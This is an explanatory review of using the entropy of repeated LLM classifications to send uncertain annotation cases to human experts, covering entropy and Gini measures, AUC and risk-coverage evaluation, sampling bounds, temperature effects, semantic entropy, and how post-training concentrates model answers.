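# Entropy of repeated LLM classifications as a signal for sending uncertain cases to expert review

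## Repeated classification, label entropy and expert review

Sorting texts into categories is routine work in the social sciences, medicine and schools. For example, coders mark police reports that mention homelessness, and teachers grade short answers. A large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict how a text continues, can do the same job from written instructions. Some of its labels are wrong, and some may change when the same model classifies the same text again with the same instructions and settings.

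Repeated classification uses this instability as a signal of how doubtful a case is. The model labels each item K times, often five or ten, and Shannon entropy, here called label entropy, is the usual measure of how much the labels vary. The user keeps the model's label when all K runs agree and sends the item to a human expert when they disagree. How well this works depends on whether disagreement identifies the cases that need an expert, and on how often the model repeats the same wrong label in every run, because the expert never sees those cases.

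### How a model applies a codebook

A codebook is a written set of categories with definitions, rules and examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) works through a codebook for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A goal to read "all the materials" that also gives the day scores 1, and one that names the five assigned articles scores 2. The researcher puts these rules and the student's text into a prompt and asks the model for a score.

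The model then computes a number for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a formula called the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities:

$$P(t_i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's number for token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The software draws the next token at random with these probabilities. If the label "1" has probability 0.7 and "2" has 0.3 at temperature 1, about seven runs in ten will return "1". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to roughly 0.84 and 0.16. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the more likely label approaches 1. Fang and colleagues stress that the most likely continuation need not be the correct label.

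Many prompts ask for a short written justification before the label. The model samples each word of that justification with some randomness, so a run that picks out a different phrase of the text early on can end with a different label.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, and most of the signal with it, though Fang and colleagues warn that a little variation can survive from causes such as the way a provider's servers schedule requests. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of labelling distorted patterns of thought, avoids temperature zero because ten identical labels might reflect strong evidence in the text or only a procedure that always takes the top option. In the same study, GPT-4o gave noticeably more varied labels than the older GPT-4 at the same temperature of 0.7. An entropy of 0.5 bits may therefore mean something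 different if the model, prompt or temperature changes.

Running a model repeatedly also differs from having a person code the same material twice. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of how readers divide ancient myths into segments, each of three model families ran ten times in fresh sessions, almost back to back. The human expert coded each myth three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months to limit the effect of memory. The study treats the results as two kinds of reliability, which seems right because a person can change their mind between readings, while a model's second run is another draw from the same probabilities.

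### The routing proposal

Routing means accepting the model's label on some items and sending the rest to a human expert. To route by label entropy, the user runs the model K times on each item, takes the most common label as the majority label, and computes the entropy of the K labels. Items with entropy at or below a chosen threshold keep their majority label. The others go to the expert, whose label replaces the model's. Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025) state the idea most clearly in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, for which they had models label Boston police narratives ten times each.

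Suppose a researcher runs the model ten times on each of 10,000 texts, and it gives the same label all ten times for 8,000 of them. With the entropy threshold at zero, the expert reads only the other 2,000, but the researcher pays for 100,000 model calls instead of 10,000. The coverage, which is the share of items accepted without human review, is 80%. Nobody checks the 8,000 accepted texts unless the researcher sets aside a sample for review.

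### Measuring the spread

Let $p_c$ be the share of the K runs that returned label $c$. The label entropy of the item, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

with labels that never occur contributing nothing. It is zero when all runs agree, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 C$ for $C$ possible labels, when the runs spread evenly over all of them. That maximum is 1 bit for two labels and about 1.58 bits for three. (Ten runs cannot split evenly three ways, so the highest attainable value with three labels is slightly lower, 1.57.)

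The agreement share is simpler. It is the fraction of runs that gave the majority label, $\max_c p_c$, and some papers call it self-consistency. Low agreement means high uncertainty, so Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, subtract it from one to get a score that rises with doubt. Gini impurity, the third common measure, is

$$G = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the recorded votes, with replacement, differ. For two labels it reduces to $2p(1-p)$, running from 0 to 0.5. That is the form used by Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, who apply it to the votes of 13 different models instead of repeated runs of one.

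For ten runs the three measures come out as follows.

| Votes in ten runs | Agreement share | Label entropy (bits) | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 8–1–1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 7–3 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 6–2–2 | 0.6 | 1.37 | 0.56 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4–3–3 | 0.4 | 1.57 | 0.66 |

The first dissenting vote raises entropy from 0 to 0.47, while moving from a 7–3 split to an even split adds only 0.12. With two labels, all three measures rank items in the same order, so the choice of measure affects only the numerical value of the threshold.

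With three labels, entropy can rank items differently from agreement share and Gini impurity. A split of 8–1–1 has more entropy than 7–3–0, despite its larger majority, because entropy rises when the minority votes are spread over more labels. Agreement share and Gini impurity both rate 7–3–0 as more uncertain. A split of 6–2–2 also has more entropy than an even split between two labels. Whether this is a defect depends on the task, since a stray third label may show that the text fits none of the categories well, or it may be noise. Li and colleagues also test a measure designed to ignore such stray votes, based on the gap between the two most common labels.

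In practice the differences between these measures look small. Li and colleagues had 14 language models grade student answers to 14 questions, five runs per answer, and ranked 14 uncertainty measures by how well each picked out the wrong grades. The average rank was 4.71 for entropy, 4.82 for agreement share and 5.20 for the gap measure. Measures that compared the wording of the models' written reasons did worse. With long free-text answers, researchers have to group the answers by meaning before computing entropy, a variant called semantic entropy. A fixed list of labels makes that step unnecessary.

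Some authors rescale entropy to run from 0 to 1, but they use different divisors. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides by the logarithm of the number of voters, which suits a codebook with more labels than voters. Others divide by the logarithm of the number of labels when there are fewer labels than voters. A 4–3–3 split of ten votes across three labels scores 0.47 by the first rule and 0.99 by the second, so a threshold copied from another paper can't be interpreted without its formula.

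*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between uncertainty, which concerns the whole distribution of possible answers, and confidence, which concerns one particular answer. Entropy measures uncertainty, while agreement share is closer to confidence because it gives the support for the label that the user is about to accept.

### Disagreement, error and ambiguity

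Researchers have proposed label entropy as a signal of different things. Some want to find human-model disagreement, where the model's majority label differs from a human reference label. Others want to find errors, meaning labels that differ from an answer known to be right. Still others want to find ambiguity, where the text or the coding rules allow careful readers to defend different labels.

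Label entropy can be zero even when the model disagrees with a human coder, as in this invented example. A town council sorts messages from residents into "complaint" and "request". One resident writes: "The lamp outside number 14 has been out since Monday. Thanks for fixing the last one so fast." A human coder files this as a request. The model returns "complaint" in all ten runs, so the label entropy is zero and the council accepts the label without expert review.

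Suppose a model labels a polite fault report a complaint in all ten runs, and a human coder labels it as not a complaint. Whether this human-model disagreement is also a model error depends on the codebook. If every report of a fault counts as a complaint, however polite, the model is right and the coder overlooked a rule. If only messages that voice displeasure count, the model has made the same error ten times. If the codebook has no rule for polite fault reports, both labels are defensible, and an expert can't determine the right one until someone writes the missing rule. The model's ten labels are identical in all three cases, so their entropy is zero and can't distinguish between them.

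High entropy can also send an expert items that have no disagreement to resolve. If the runs had split 6–4 in favour of "request", the majority label would have matched the coder's, but the expert would still have reviewed the item. That review would achieve nothing if the codebook had a clear rule, but it could be very useful if the codebook lacked one, because it would expose the gap.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model's label differs from a human's, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the rule may permit both readings. The comparison alone cannot show which. Fang and colleagues note that even carefully built reference sets contain mistakes. Relins and colleagues conflate disagreement, ambiguity and error in the sentence where they propose routing. They infer from a link between entropy and disagreement with human labels that entropy can be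 used to find ambiguous cases, and that this might improve accuracy. Each of those steps needs its own evidence. Researchers can test for disagreement with an agreed human label, but they need an answer key to test for error and several people coding the same items independently to test for ambiguity.

*Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation* (2026), which covers judging physical exercises from motion sensors, gives each repetition of an exercise a distribution over labels and defines the entropy of that distribution as a graded measure of the repetition's ambiguity. For repeated votes from one language model, the idea that entropy reflects ambiguity is a hypothesis. He et al. note that their entropy-based score for each label measures the disagreement associated with that label and does not establish whether any prediction is incorrect.

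### Yardsticks for the signal

Rank correlation suits targets that come in degrees, such as the amount of disagreement among five human coders. It compares each item's position when the items are sorted by label entropy with its position when they are sorted by human disagreement. Spearman's coefficient, the most common version, is +1 when the two orders match, 0 when they show no tendency to match or reverse, and −1 when one reverses the other. Tied items share an average rank, which matters here because many items usually tie at zero entropy. Li and colleagues use the same coefficient to check whether an extra run changes the order in which items would go to review.

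When the target is a plain yes or no, most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item has higher entropy than a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1.0 for perfect separation (*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, 2026).

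Suppose a model classifies five items repeatedly and gets two wrong. The wrong items have entropies of 0 and 0.88, and the right ones have entropies of 0, 0 and 0.47. The AUC is the share of the six wrong-right pairs in which the wrong item has the higher entropy, with each tie counted as half. The wrong item at 0.88 is higher in all three of its pairs. The wrong item at 0 ties in two pairs and is lower in the third, which adds one to the count. The AUC is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, and it falls short of 1 only because the model gave one item the same wrong label every time.

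Unanimous errors limit how well label entropy can separate errors from correct items. If a share $c$ of the errors and a share $r$ of the correct items are unanimous, the AUC of label entropy cannot exceed $1 - c + cr/2$. For example, if half the errors and 80% of the correct items are unanimous, the AUC is at most 0.70, however well entropy ranks the remaining items.

The AUC also does not depend on how rare bad items are. With 20 errors in 1,000 items, the review pile can still be mostly correct labels even when the AUC is good. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the area under the precision-recall curve is preferred for such imbalanced data, which reflects how many of the flagged items are bad.

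The risk-coverage curve comes closest to the decision a user has to make. For a classifier that may abstain, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of cases the classifier answers and selective risk as its average loss on those cases. The curve plots risk against coverage. If each mistake counts as one, the risk is the error rate on the answered cases. Some papers present the same information by plotting accuracy on the answered cases against the share rejected.

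In a hypothetical set of 100 items, the model labels 12 wrongly. Sixty items get the same label on every run, and three of those labels are wrong. Accepting everything gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 12%, while accepting only the unanimous items gives a coverage of 60% and a risk of 5%. A stricter entropy threshold cannot reduce the risk further, because all unanimous items have the same entropy. Dropping some of the 60 at random leaves the risk at 5% on average, so the risk-coverage curve is flat below 60% coverage, at a height set by the share of unanimous labels that are wrong. If the reference is a human label rather than a known answer, the vertical axis shows the rate of human-model disagreement, and some of that disagreement may come from human error.

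### Vote entropy and sleep staging

The formula was used before LLMs in active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program reduces the labelling it needs by choosing which training examples a person should label. In *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011, first published in 1999), Argamon-Engelson and Dagan drew several versions of a classifier at random from those that fit the training data so far and had them vote on each new example. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which they called vote entropy, and requested a human label when it passed a threshold. In tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on, the method reached a given accuracy with far fewer labelled examples than training on all the text in sequence.

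Their coin example shows how their committee differs from ten runs of one model. Four models estimate the chance that a red coin lands heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. All four predict heads, so the vote entropy is zero, even though each model's uncertainty about the outcome is close to the maximum (0.98 bits on average). For a blue coin, the estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, so the predictions split evenly and the vote entropy is 1. More data would help with the blue coin but would not change the prediction for the red one, and vote entropy was designed to distinguish these two cases.

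Sampling one language model ten times at temperature 1 draws ten labels from a single probability distribution. The labels scatter when the model's probabilities are near even. Label entropy therefore uses the same formula as vote entropy but estimates the entropy of one model's distribution, which Argamon-Engelson and Dagan advised against using alone.

Using uncertainty to send finished work for review, rather than to choose training examples, also predates LLM annotation. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues did this for sleep staging in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* (2021). In sleep staging, a technician or a program assigns each 30-second epoch of a night's recording to one of five stages. Their classifier used a single channel of brain activity and gave a probability for each stage. They computed entropy directly from those probabilities, without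 repeated runs, and flagged every epoch above 1 bit, the entropy when two stages are equally likely and the rest are ruled out. A technician who had not seen the earlier scores then reviewed the flagged epochs.

Entropy was somewhat useful for detecting errors. Across 17,426 epochs from 20 test nights, it averaged 0.63 bits when the classifier was right and 1.07 bits when it was wrong. For the light sleep stage N1, the relation reversed, with averages of 1.32 bits for correct epochs and 1.11 bits for incorrect ones.

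The technician's review did not improve average agreement with the reference scoring. Kang and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.55 before the review and about 0.54 after it. Agreement fell on seven of the 20 nights, on one of them from 0.55 to 0.15. Counting only the corrections between clinically important stages raised the average to 0.64. Replacing every flagged epoch with the reference answer raised it to 0.83, and the paper's abstract reports this idealised improvement of 0.28. Kang and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to the reference standard, because human scorers also disagree about certain stages, especially between wakefulness and N1, and the classifier's entropy was often high on the same epochs.

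## What the spread of samples can show in principle

### Entropy and correctness

A researcher can compute label entropy without knowing the correct answers, because the only input is the model's own labels. Two items can therefore have the same entropy even though the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

Suppose a town council receives one message about noise and one about parking. For both, the model returns "complaint" with probability 0.97 and "request" with probability 0.03, which gives an entropy of 0.19 bits. In the answer key, the noise message is a complaint and the parking message is a request. Because the model's labels for both messages come from the same distribution, no statistic computed from those labels alone can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

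More runs don't help. As runs are added, each label's share approaches the model's probability for it, so a thousand runs would return "request" about 30 times for each message. More runs can also make the majority label more likely to be wrong. If the wrong label has probability 0.6, a single run is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of 11 runs is wrong 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs is wrong 98% of the time.

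*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a self-consistent error. The model answers a question once at temperature zero and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers mean the same thing and are wrong, the error is self-consistent. Any method that treats agreement as evidence of correctness will accept such an answer.

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the usual uncertainty measures for language models are a form of clustering. They measure how tightly a model's answers group together, and tightly grouped answers can still be wrong. This is correct for a single item, but over many items entropy can still correlate with error. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves under what conditions it must.

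Their proof assumes that each item has exactly one right answer, so high entropy means some runs must be wrong. With two labels and an entropy of at least 0.88 bits, neither label can have a probability above 0.7, so a single run has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. When entropy is low, the right label may have nearly all of the probability or nearly none, so low entropy can't show whether an individual item is classified correctly.

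Tomov and colleagues can only put an upper limit on how often the model is confidently wrong. The limit depends on the model's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label. If entropy is below 0.47 bits, the top label has a probability of at least 0.9. If that label is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 3.3 bits. Suppose the average loss over all items is 0.5 bits. Then at most 0.5/3.3, or 15%, of all items can be confidently wrong. If 80% of items have low entropy, at most 19% of those can be wrong.

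That guarantee is loose and doesn't come from the entropy. A researcher can calculate the average loss only on items whose right answers are known.

### What ten runs can measure

Ten runs give only a crude estimate even of the model's own distribution. If the model gives a label with probability 0.9, all ten runs return that label with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so about a third of such items look perfectly stable.

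The same reasoning gives a bound in the other direction. Let $q$ be the chance that a run returns any label other than the one seen so far. The probability of $K$ unanimous runs is $(1-q)^K$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^K = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

For ten runs, $0.05^{1/10}$ is 0.741, so $q$ could be as high as 26%. For fifty runs, $0.05^{1/50}$ is 0.942, so the bound is about 6%. For large $K$, the bound is approximately $3/K$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

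| Runs | Chance that a label with probability 0.9 is unanimous | 95% upper bound on the chance of another label, after unanimous runs | Entropy at that bound, two labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 12% | 14% | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.32 |

Five unanimous runs are thus compatible with a model whose answers are nearly as random as a coin toss. Lowering the bound to under 1% takes 299 runs. These calculations assume independent runs, so they don't hold if the software returns a stored reply instead of sampling a new one.

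The bound is a worst case for one item. In a dataset, the number of unstable items that appear stable also depends on how many unstable items there are. Suppose the model always gives the same label on 700 of 1,000 items and gives its usual label with probability 0.9 on the other 300. Ten runs would be unanimous on about 805 items, and about 105 of those (13%) would be unstable. With fifty runs, one or two unstable items would still get unanimous labels. The extra runs would not reveal any errors among the 700 stable items, because their labels never change.

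Entropy computed from the observed label shares, which statisticians call the plug-in estimate, is also too low on average. In the simplest case, a model picks between two labels at even odds, so the true entropy is 1 bit. Two runs agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving 1, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits. It falls short because entropy is a concave function of the shares, so random variation in them lowers it more in one direction than it raises it in the other.

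For larger samples, the shortfall is roughly $(C-1)/(2K\ln 2)$ bits with $C$ possible labels. The Miller-Madow correction adds this amount back, using the number of labels $m$ that actually appeared:

$$\hat H_{MM} = \hat H + \frac{m-1}{2K\ln 2}$$

For a label with probability 0.9, the true entropy is 0.47 bits. The plug-in estimate from ten runs averages 0.38, and the Miller-Madow correction raises the average to 0.43. The correction is zero for a unanimous item because only one label appears ($m = 1$). With two labels, it adds the same 0.07 bits to every split item. It therefore doesn't change the order of the items or which ones are selected by a rule that sends every split item to the expert.

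The problem is worse when there are many possible answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared entropy estimates from ten free-text answers with a more reliable estimate based on 100 answers and their probabilities. The plug-in estimate was too low on average. The paper's correction builds on an old idea from ecology, that if many species in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed others. In a 9–1 split, one of the ten labels appears only once, so the estimated coverage is 90%. Chao-Shen, an established estimator that uses this coverage, raises the entropy estimate for this split from 0.47 to 0.76 bits. A unanimous sample has no label that appears only once, so its estimate stays at zero.

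McCabe and colleagues' own corrected estimate of entropy was closer to the reference entropy than the plug-in estimate was in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. But for flagging wrong answers, estimates of the number of distinct answers ranked above every corrected entropy estimate they tested, so measuring entropy more accurately is evidently a different problem from finding errors.

### The same preference at different temperatures

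By the softmax formula, a label $c$ with probability $p_c$ at temperature 1 has, at temperature $T$, the probability

$$p_c(T) = \frac{p_c^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

for a model that writes the label directly as a single token. Odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5, because $1/T$ is 2 and 9 squared is 81. At temperature 2, they become 3 to 1.

| Temperature | Odds | Label entropy (bits) | Chance that ten runs agree |
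|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 0.10 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 23 to 1 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.47 | 35% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 0.81 | 6% |

The same label is the most probable in every row. With a threshold of 0.3 bits on the true entropy, the item would go to an expert at temperature 1 but not at 0.7. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore can't carry over to another. The share of unanimous items can't either, and its measured change with temperature varies by model and task.

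Another common setting, nucleus sampling (top-p), can remove the variation altogether. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.9, a label with probability 0.92 reaches the total by itself, so every run returns that label. Researchers who report only the temperature omit a setting that readers need to interpret the entropies.

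### When the model writes its reasons first

When the model writes a justification before the label, the probability of label $y$ for text $x$ is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that it might write:

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x, r)$$

Suppose that, for the message about the broken street lamp, the model's explanation focuses on the lamp being out since Monday in 60% of runs, and "complaint" then follows with probability 0.98. In the other 40%, the explanation focuses on the thanks for the last repair, and "complaint" follows with probability 0.05. The overall probability of "complaint" is then 0.61, and the label entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum.

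Within any single run, the label looks quite certain. Once the model has written its explanation, the label probabilities have an entropy of only 0.14 or 0.29 bits, depending on the explanation. The probabilities from one run would miss nearly all of the variation in labels, because that variation arises earlier, from differences in what the model writes about.

Token probabilities can replace repeated runs when the model writes the label immediately and the provider reveals the probabilities of all the labels. One call then gives the exact distribution. This is better than sampling because ten runs will all return a label with probability 0.97 about 74% of the time, hiding the other 3% that the token probabilities show. If a label takes several tokens, the user multiplies their probabilities, and if the model may write "Complaint" or "complaint", the user adds the probabilities of the two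 spellings.

When the model reasons before giving a label, the sum runs over too many possible texts to calculate, so the user has to sample. Repeated runs are also the only option if the provider hides the probabilities. Asking for the label first would make the one-call method possible again, but it would change the classifier, because the model would choose the label without the reasoning.

The rule that temperature never changes the preferred label can also fail when the model reasons before answering. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model follows line of reasoning A with probability 0.4 and line B with probability 0.6. A always leads to "request", while B leads to "request" with probability 0.4 and to "complaint" with probability 0.6. The total probability of "request" is then 0.64. At temperature zero, however, the model takes line B and then chooses "complaint". A single run at temperature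 zero can therefore disagree with the majority of runs at temperature 1.

### Semantic entropy and its limit

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) popularized adding up the probabilities of different texts that give the same answer. The aim was to measure uncertainty in free-text answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one. The method samples ten answers at temperature 1, uses a language model to check which pairs imply each other, and groups those that do. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups. A simpler version counts the answers in each group and ignores their probabilities. Its formula is the same as the one for label entropy, with groups in place of labels.

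Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. The grouping step sometimes caused errors. For example, when asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, a model gave the year in some answers and the full date in others. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

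A fixed list of labels removes the grouping problem but not a more serious limit that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They designed the measure for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of reasoning and answers that are consistently wrong because of a misconception in the training data, and they write that the method "does not guarantee factuality".

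Farquhar and colleagues tested factual recall and word problems, and they withheld background passages to make the questions harder. A classifier usually receives the whole text, so its mistakes may come less often from missing facts and more often from a settled misreading of a rule, which repeats across samples.

Tan and colleagues measured the limit by testing semantic entropy separately on consistent and inconsistent errors, using four models and two sets of questions. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones. The cap that unanimous errors put on the AUC accounts for the low figures: when every error is unanimous and 80% of the correct answers are too, the cap is 0.40. (A few values slightly above 0.5 probably reflect new samples or differences in grouping.)

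The model's internal activations do contain some information about these errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations, and it reached 0.75 to 0.86 on the same consistent errors. That approach needs access to the activations and questions with known answers, and repeated runs are appealing because they need neither.

### How post-training concentrates the answers

Whether low entropy is reassuring also depends on how the developer trained the model. The base model first learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. These two stages train the model toward different distributions of answers.

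Suppose that among texts of a certain kind, which the model can't tell apart, "complaint" is right 70% of the time. Base training minimises log loss, and the loss is lowest when the model gives "complaint" a probability of exactly 0.7. Now suppose that post-training pays one point for a right label and nothing for a wrong one. If the model answers "complaint" with probability $a$, the expected reward is

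$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a$$

which is highest at $a = 1$. The best policy is to answer "complaint" every time. Label entropy falls from 0.88 bits to zero, while 30% of the labels are still wrong. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, so the concentration is rarely complete, but the pressure is in that direction.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled answers at temperature 1 from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the agreement share, which is the fraction of samples that give the majority answer, with accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among questions with an agreement share of 0.7, about 70% of the majority answers are right. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence came close to this, but post-trained models did not do so reliably.

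Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base training removes calibration errors that are easy to fix. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its agreement share was 0.7, lowering that share would reduce the loss, so training should lower it. This works only if the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. It often can't when it reasons at length first, and they found that even base models lost their calibration in that case. Most people who use LLMs for annotation use post-trained models, and many ask for reasoning, so they can't read an agreement share of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

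Other measurements also show entropy falling during post-training. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first generated token fell steadily during reinforcement learning, which trains the model with rewards, mostly because of examples with high rewards. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss, as did lowering the temperature. Scoring rules may add to the effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the point that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better choice.

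The largest reported effect on errors is in *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. Base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

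Part of that increase is because the post-trained models were confident more often, including when they were right. The error rate among confident answers is more useful to someone who plans to accept those answers without review. Calculated from the published counts, this rate rose from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the post-trained ones. Huang, Li and colleagues also sampled ten more answers to each question with a confident error, and the post-trained models repeated the same false answer every time in 68% of cases.

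They attribute most of the increase to changes in the model's weights rather than to the chat format, but their counts only partly support this. Removing the chat format cut confident errors by 47% in one model, 59% in another and 83% in a third, although all three still made at least four times as many as their base versions did. Evidently, the format of a prompt can change how concentrated the answers are, even when the question stays the same.

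*The Alignment Paradox* also reports that the AUC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones, which would make it useless. Other studies found higher scores after post-training. On ordinary trivia questions, Tomov and colleagues found scores of 0.80 to 0.91 for three base models and 0.73 to 0.84 for their post-trained versions, and one of the three improved. The chat models in Farquhar and colleagues' tests averaged 0.79. The most likely reason for the difference is that *The Alignment Paradox* drew its repeated samples for confident errors, with top-p at 0.9, and entropy was bound to do badly on those cases. Post-training seems to weaken the signal without destroying it, by an amount that depends on the model. All of these results come from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

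### Ambiguity and ignorance

Entropy can be high because the text supports two labels or because the model lacks the knowledge to apply the rule. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

The standard way to separate them is a decomposition that Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out and then criticise:

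$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y\mid\theta)\big] + I(Y;\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $\theta$ is a model's parameters, which vary across a collection of models that the training data could have produced. $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities. The next term is the average of the models' separate entropies, which researchers interpret as ambiguity. The last term, the mutual information between label and parameters, measures how much the models differ, which researchers interpret as ignorance.

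If two models both give "complaint" and "request" equal probability, the total entropy is 1 bit, the average entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. If one model always returns "complaint" and the other always returns "request", the pooled labels are still evenly split and the total is still 1 bit, but the average entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

Estimating the mutual information requires varying the parameters, but ten runs of one model vary only the random draws. With a single $\theta$, the mutual information is zero by construction, so the formula attributes all of the entropy to ambiguity, even if the labels split because the model lacked information about a technical term. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's committee could separate its two coins because its members had different parameters.

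Varying the reasoning isn't enough either. In the street-lamp example, the same arithmetic splits the total of 0.97 bits into an average of 0.20 bits within each line of reasoning and 0.77 bits between them. The 0.77 bits measure how much the label depends on the reasoning, but a model's reasoning might vary because the message can be read in two ways.

In ordinary machine learning, researchers train five to ten networks and compare them. This is far too expensive for language models, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that the mutual information has no tractable estimator at that scale. Researchers often compare a handful of different LLMs instead. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, for example, treats the spread within one model as aleatoric and adds a measure of disagreement between models of similar size, because a single model can mislead by repeating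 the same wrong answer. Other researchers treat the spread within one model as epistemic, a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

Wimmer and colleagues doubt that the decomposition works even with a good collection of models. Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Total uncertainty is 1 bit, and the formula assigns 0.72 of it to ambiguity and only 0.28 to ignorance, which is strange for a learner that knows nothing. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variation can change category when the model or its inputs change. For example, the lamp message is ambiguous until someone adds a rule for polite fault reports to the codebook. After that, the message has a right answer, and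 a model that still splits its labels is failing to apply the rule.

Tomov and colleagues instead compare the model's distribution $p$ with a true distribution of answers $p^*$. The entropy of $p^*$ is the ambiguity, and the model's ignorance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p^*$ to $p$, which is zero only when the two match. They prove that $p$ alone does not determine the ignorance. For any $p$, the true distribution might be identical, which would make the ignorance zero. But $p^*$ might also put all its probability on the label that is least likely under $p$. With $C$ labels, the model gives that label a probability of at most $1/C$, so the ignorance would be at least $\log_2 C$ bits. If the model splits evenly between two labels, the ignorance could be 0 if careful coders also split evenly, or 1 bit if they all chose the same label.

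To test this, they built two sets of questions with several valid answers, such as naming one component of the fire triangle. They estimated $p^*$ from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia, which gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They then used a score similar to the AUC to check whether items with more ignorance, by their definition, also had higher semantic entropy. Across six models, the score was 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia questions with one answer, but 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67 on the two ambiguous sets. Mutual information across three LLMs did no better, scoring at least 0.85 on the single-answer questions but only 0.50 to 0.60 on the ambiguous ones. On the most ambiguous questions, the relation between ignorance and entropy turned negative.

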